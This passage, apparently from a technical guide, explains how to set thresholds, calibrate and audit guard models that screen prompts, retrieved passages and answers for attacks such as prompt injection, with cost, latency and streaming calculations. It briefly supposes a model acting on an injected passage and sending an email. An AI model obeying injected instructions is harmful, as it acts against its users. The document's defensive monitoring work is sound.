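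*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

For instance, an answer about shift changes may contain a phone number that is either the warehouse switchboard or an employee's private mobile. Masking the switchboard number does little harm, because the reader can look it up elsewhere. If leaking a private number is 20 times as harmful, the application should mask the number when the probability that it is private exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

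If the detector returns no span, the application can only block the whole answer or let it through. If a needless block does 5 units of harm, because the reader also loses the information about shifts, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. A 10% probability therefore justifies masking the number but not blocking the answer.

These costs are invented, and real ones vary with the user and the task. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Shire and Kim point out that text blocked by a detector never reaches the model, so the block is final. If the model itself refuses, it can sometimes still answer after further reasoning or a reworded request.

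The rule also means that low precision is sometimes acceptable. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking a question is a 1/101 chance that it is an attack, or about 1%. In the example, 6.5% of flagged questions are attacks, so blocking all of them is worthwhile. The false alarms do 999 units of harm, and the blocked attacks would have done 7,000. If a missed attack did only 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, the blocked attacks would have done 700 units, and the company would do better without the detector.

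A stricter threshold can improve precision and still raise total cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack costs 100. The original detector raises 999 false alarms and misses 30 attacks a day, for a total cost of about 4,000 units. The stricter threshold raises only 100 false alarms, but its recall is 40%, so it misses 60 attacks and the daily total rises to 6,100 units.

Instead of allowing or blocking a text, an application can send it to a human reviewer. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used illustrative penalties of 1 for a needless block, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. If *p* is the probability that a text is an attack, the expected penalty is 100*p* for allowing it and 1 − *p* for blocking it. With a reviewer who never made mistakes, review would have the lowest expected penalty when both of these exceeded 0.5. The application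 would therefore allow texts with an attack probability below 0.5%, block those above 50% and send the rest to the reviewer.

### Whether a score is a probability

The cost rule works only if the detector is calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of the texts it scores at about 0.05 are harmful. To measure calibration, researchers often group the verdicts by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. If a detector is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and only 80% of them are correct, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group.

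Guard models have generally been overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on users' questions, for WildGuard, and 11.4 points on answers, for MD-Judge. Good classification did not ensure good calibration, as WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on a set of jailbreaks but a calibration error of 34.9 points.

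More recent results are better but still imperfect. Lek and colleagues measured average errors of 8.75 points for their own LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. In their tests, Qwen3Guard also gave many more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard, although it was slightly better at ranking harmful texts. These confident errors matter most to an application that acts on confident verdicts without review.

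A guard that is calibrated on a test set can still be badly wrong in use, because a test set usually contains far more harmful texts than real traffic. LLaDA-Guard's conversion of scores to probabilities assumes that half of all texts are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with one attack per 999 harmless questions, the odds become

9 × 1/999 ≈ 0.009,

which is a probability of about 0.9%. Under the rule with a 1% threshold, the application should let this text through despite its score of 0.9. The correction is valid only if the attacks and the harmless texts each resemble those in the test set. An unfamiliar document format breaks that condition.

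Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling. It divides the detector's raw value *z* by a number *T* before converting it to a probability:

*p* = σ(*z*/*T*).

A raw value of −4.6 normally gives a probability of 1%. Dividing it by *T* = 5 gives −0.92, which raises the probability to 28%. Developers choose *T* to fit a set of labelled examples. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the order of the texts or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Liu, Huang and colleagues found this method better for judging answers. For judging questions, they preferred contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general bias towards one verdict and needs no labelled examples.

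An experiment by Lan and colleagues shows the limits of correcting a model's scores. On 47,611 test texts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 93% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5, and its average score for a missed attack was 1.1%. Temperature scaling raised that average to 28.7% but did not catch any more attacks at that threshold. Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities that software can act on, missed 65% of the attacks. Its calibration error was 54 points, only slightly better than Prompt Guard's 57 after scaling.

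Both errors are partly due to the test. Attacks made up 88% of the texts, and most of them came from BIPIA, whose definition of an attack is disputed. The experiment cannot show how well calibrated either model would be on a company's own traffic, but it does not support using a model's probabilities without first checking them on that traffic.

Some guards return scores that are hardly usable for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard for images and text that reasons before it gives a verdict. Practically all of its scores (99.8%) were close to 0 or 1, which left almost none in between for a threshold to separate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave its verdict without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5.

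A developer who chooses the threshold directly on labelled texts does not need calibrated scores. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the false alarms and misses, adjusts the counts to the expected base rate, weights each type of error by its severity and picks the threshold with the lowest total. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which concerns the choice between a simple and a complex model for each input, proves that a threshold chosen on held-out labelled data can keep the error rate within a set limit even if the scores are badly calibrated. In its experiments, calibration made the choice of threshold more stable, but efficiency depended mainly on how well the scores ranked the inputs. The labelled texts must still resemble future traffic.

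### Estimating what the detectors missed

Operators discover false alarms when users complain or reviewers read the flagged texts. Missed attacks usually prompt neither complaints nor review, so someone has to look for them by reading a random sample of the texts that passed.

In the original example, 98,931 questions pass each day and 30 of them are attacks. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will most likely find none. If *m* is the share of attacks among the passed texts, the probability of finding none in *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

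*m* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean sample of *n* texts is therefore consistent with a share of up to about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 texts the limit is 0.3%, or about 297 missed attacks a day. With 70 attacks caught, all the company could conclude is that recall is probably at least 70/367, or 19%. It would need a clean sample of about 9,900 texts to show that no more than 30 attacks a day get through.

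The Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless outputs, which by the same rule suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.9%. Outputs from one task are alike, so it is safer to count the 97 tasks instead. On that count, the detector might still block up to about 3% of tasks.

A company can find more missed attacks by reading texts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the passed questions scored in this range. Reviewers read 500 of them and find 5 attacks, which suggests about 20 in the group. They also read 500 of the other 96,931 and find none, but by the rule above, that larger group could still contain up to about 580 attacks. Sampling near the threshold is a good way to collect examples for retraining, but it gives little information about the total. The attacks that Prompt Guard missed had a low average score, which suggests that many misses are far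 below the threshold.

Audit reviewers may also overlook attacks, such as an instruction injected into a long passage. The company can estimate how often this happens by adding test attacks to the sample without telling reviewers which texts are tests. The sample may also contain private messages that reviewers have no right to see.

### Review work and delay

If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, reviewing the 1,069 daily alarms at a 1% false-positive rate takes almost 36 hours, the work of about five people. At 0.1%, the 170 daily alarms take under six hours. At the 1% rate, fourteen of every fifteen alarms are false, which may also lead reviewers to dismiss a real attack out of habit.

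Sending only uncertain cases to review reduces the work if the detector can reliably decide most cases itself. Lan and colleagues tested three detectors, each with the language model GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the detectors had to send 91.9% to 92.6% of all inputs to the reviewer. Even then, the combined systems wrongly flagged 41% to 46% of the harmless texts.

The reviewer's threshold largely caused these false alarms. Lan and colleagues chose a threshold that missed no attacks in a separate set of examples, but it also flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples in that set. Under their illustrative costs, the systems cost about 1.35 to 1.39 units per input, while blocking every input in this test would have cost only 0.12 because so few were harmless. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of review in a real application, but it does show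 that a poor reviewer can cancel the benefit of careful routing.

*UniGuard* (2026) warns of a related mistake in comparing systems that defer uncertain cases. A guard trained without a special calibration step had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but only because it deferred far more cases. Developers therefore need to see the share of cases deferred alongside any such score.

Automatic review adds delay. In Lan and colleagues' setup, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model took 0.044 seconds on average, Jev 0.19 seconds and GPT-5.5 3.9 seconds, with one GPT-5.5 request in twenty taking more than 6.6 seconds. The Jev and GPT-5.5 times include the connection to an outside service. GuardrailAgent, which calls a language model several times, took 6.8 seconds to check the question and 3.6 to check the answer. Running both checks cost about $0.009 per exchange, or around $900 a day for 100,000 questions.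 The filter and answer check by Ramakrishnan and Balaji added only 0.023 and 0.045 seconds.

In a cascade, flagged questions take much longer than the average. If Prompt Guard checks every question and sends the 1,069 it flags to GPT-5.5, the average delay is 0.044 + 0.0107 × 3.9, or about 0.09 seconds, but the 999 people whose harmless questions are flagged wait about four seconds each. The application can reduce the added delay by checking the question while it searches for passages, and by checking the passages in parallel. If the model can take actions, the application should not give it the passages until their check is complete, because flagging a passage later cannot undo an email that the model has already sent.

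### Answers shown before the check ends

If an assistant displays its answer as the model writes it, at 50 tokens per second, a check that takes 3.6 seconds finishes after the user has seen another 180 tokens. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so the user can see all of it before the check finishes. Removing an insult from the screen at that point limits the offence, but the application cannot take back a number that the user has read or copied.

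The safest option is to check the complete answer before showing it, but for a 500-token answer the user would see nothing for ten seconds, plus the time for the check. A compromise is to hold back a short stretch of text at a time and release it once it has passed. With 50-token stretches, the display runs about one second behind the model, plus the time for each check.

Each check should also include the preceding text, since a phone number may begin in one stretch and end in the next. Holding back a little text after the number also helps, because the words that follow may help identify it.

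A 500-token answer now gets ten checks instead of one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check, up to 1% of harmless answers would stop partway through. The true figure is probably lower, because the checks cover much of the same text and are likely to give the same result. For the same reason, the extra checks are unlikely to catch something the detector has already missed. A developer can measure both effects by running the detector on stored answers, in the same segments that users would see, and counting how many answers it interrupts.
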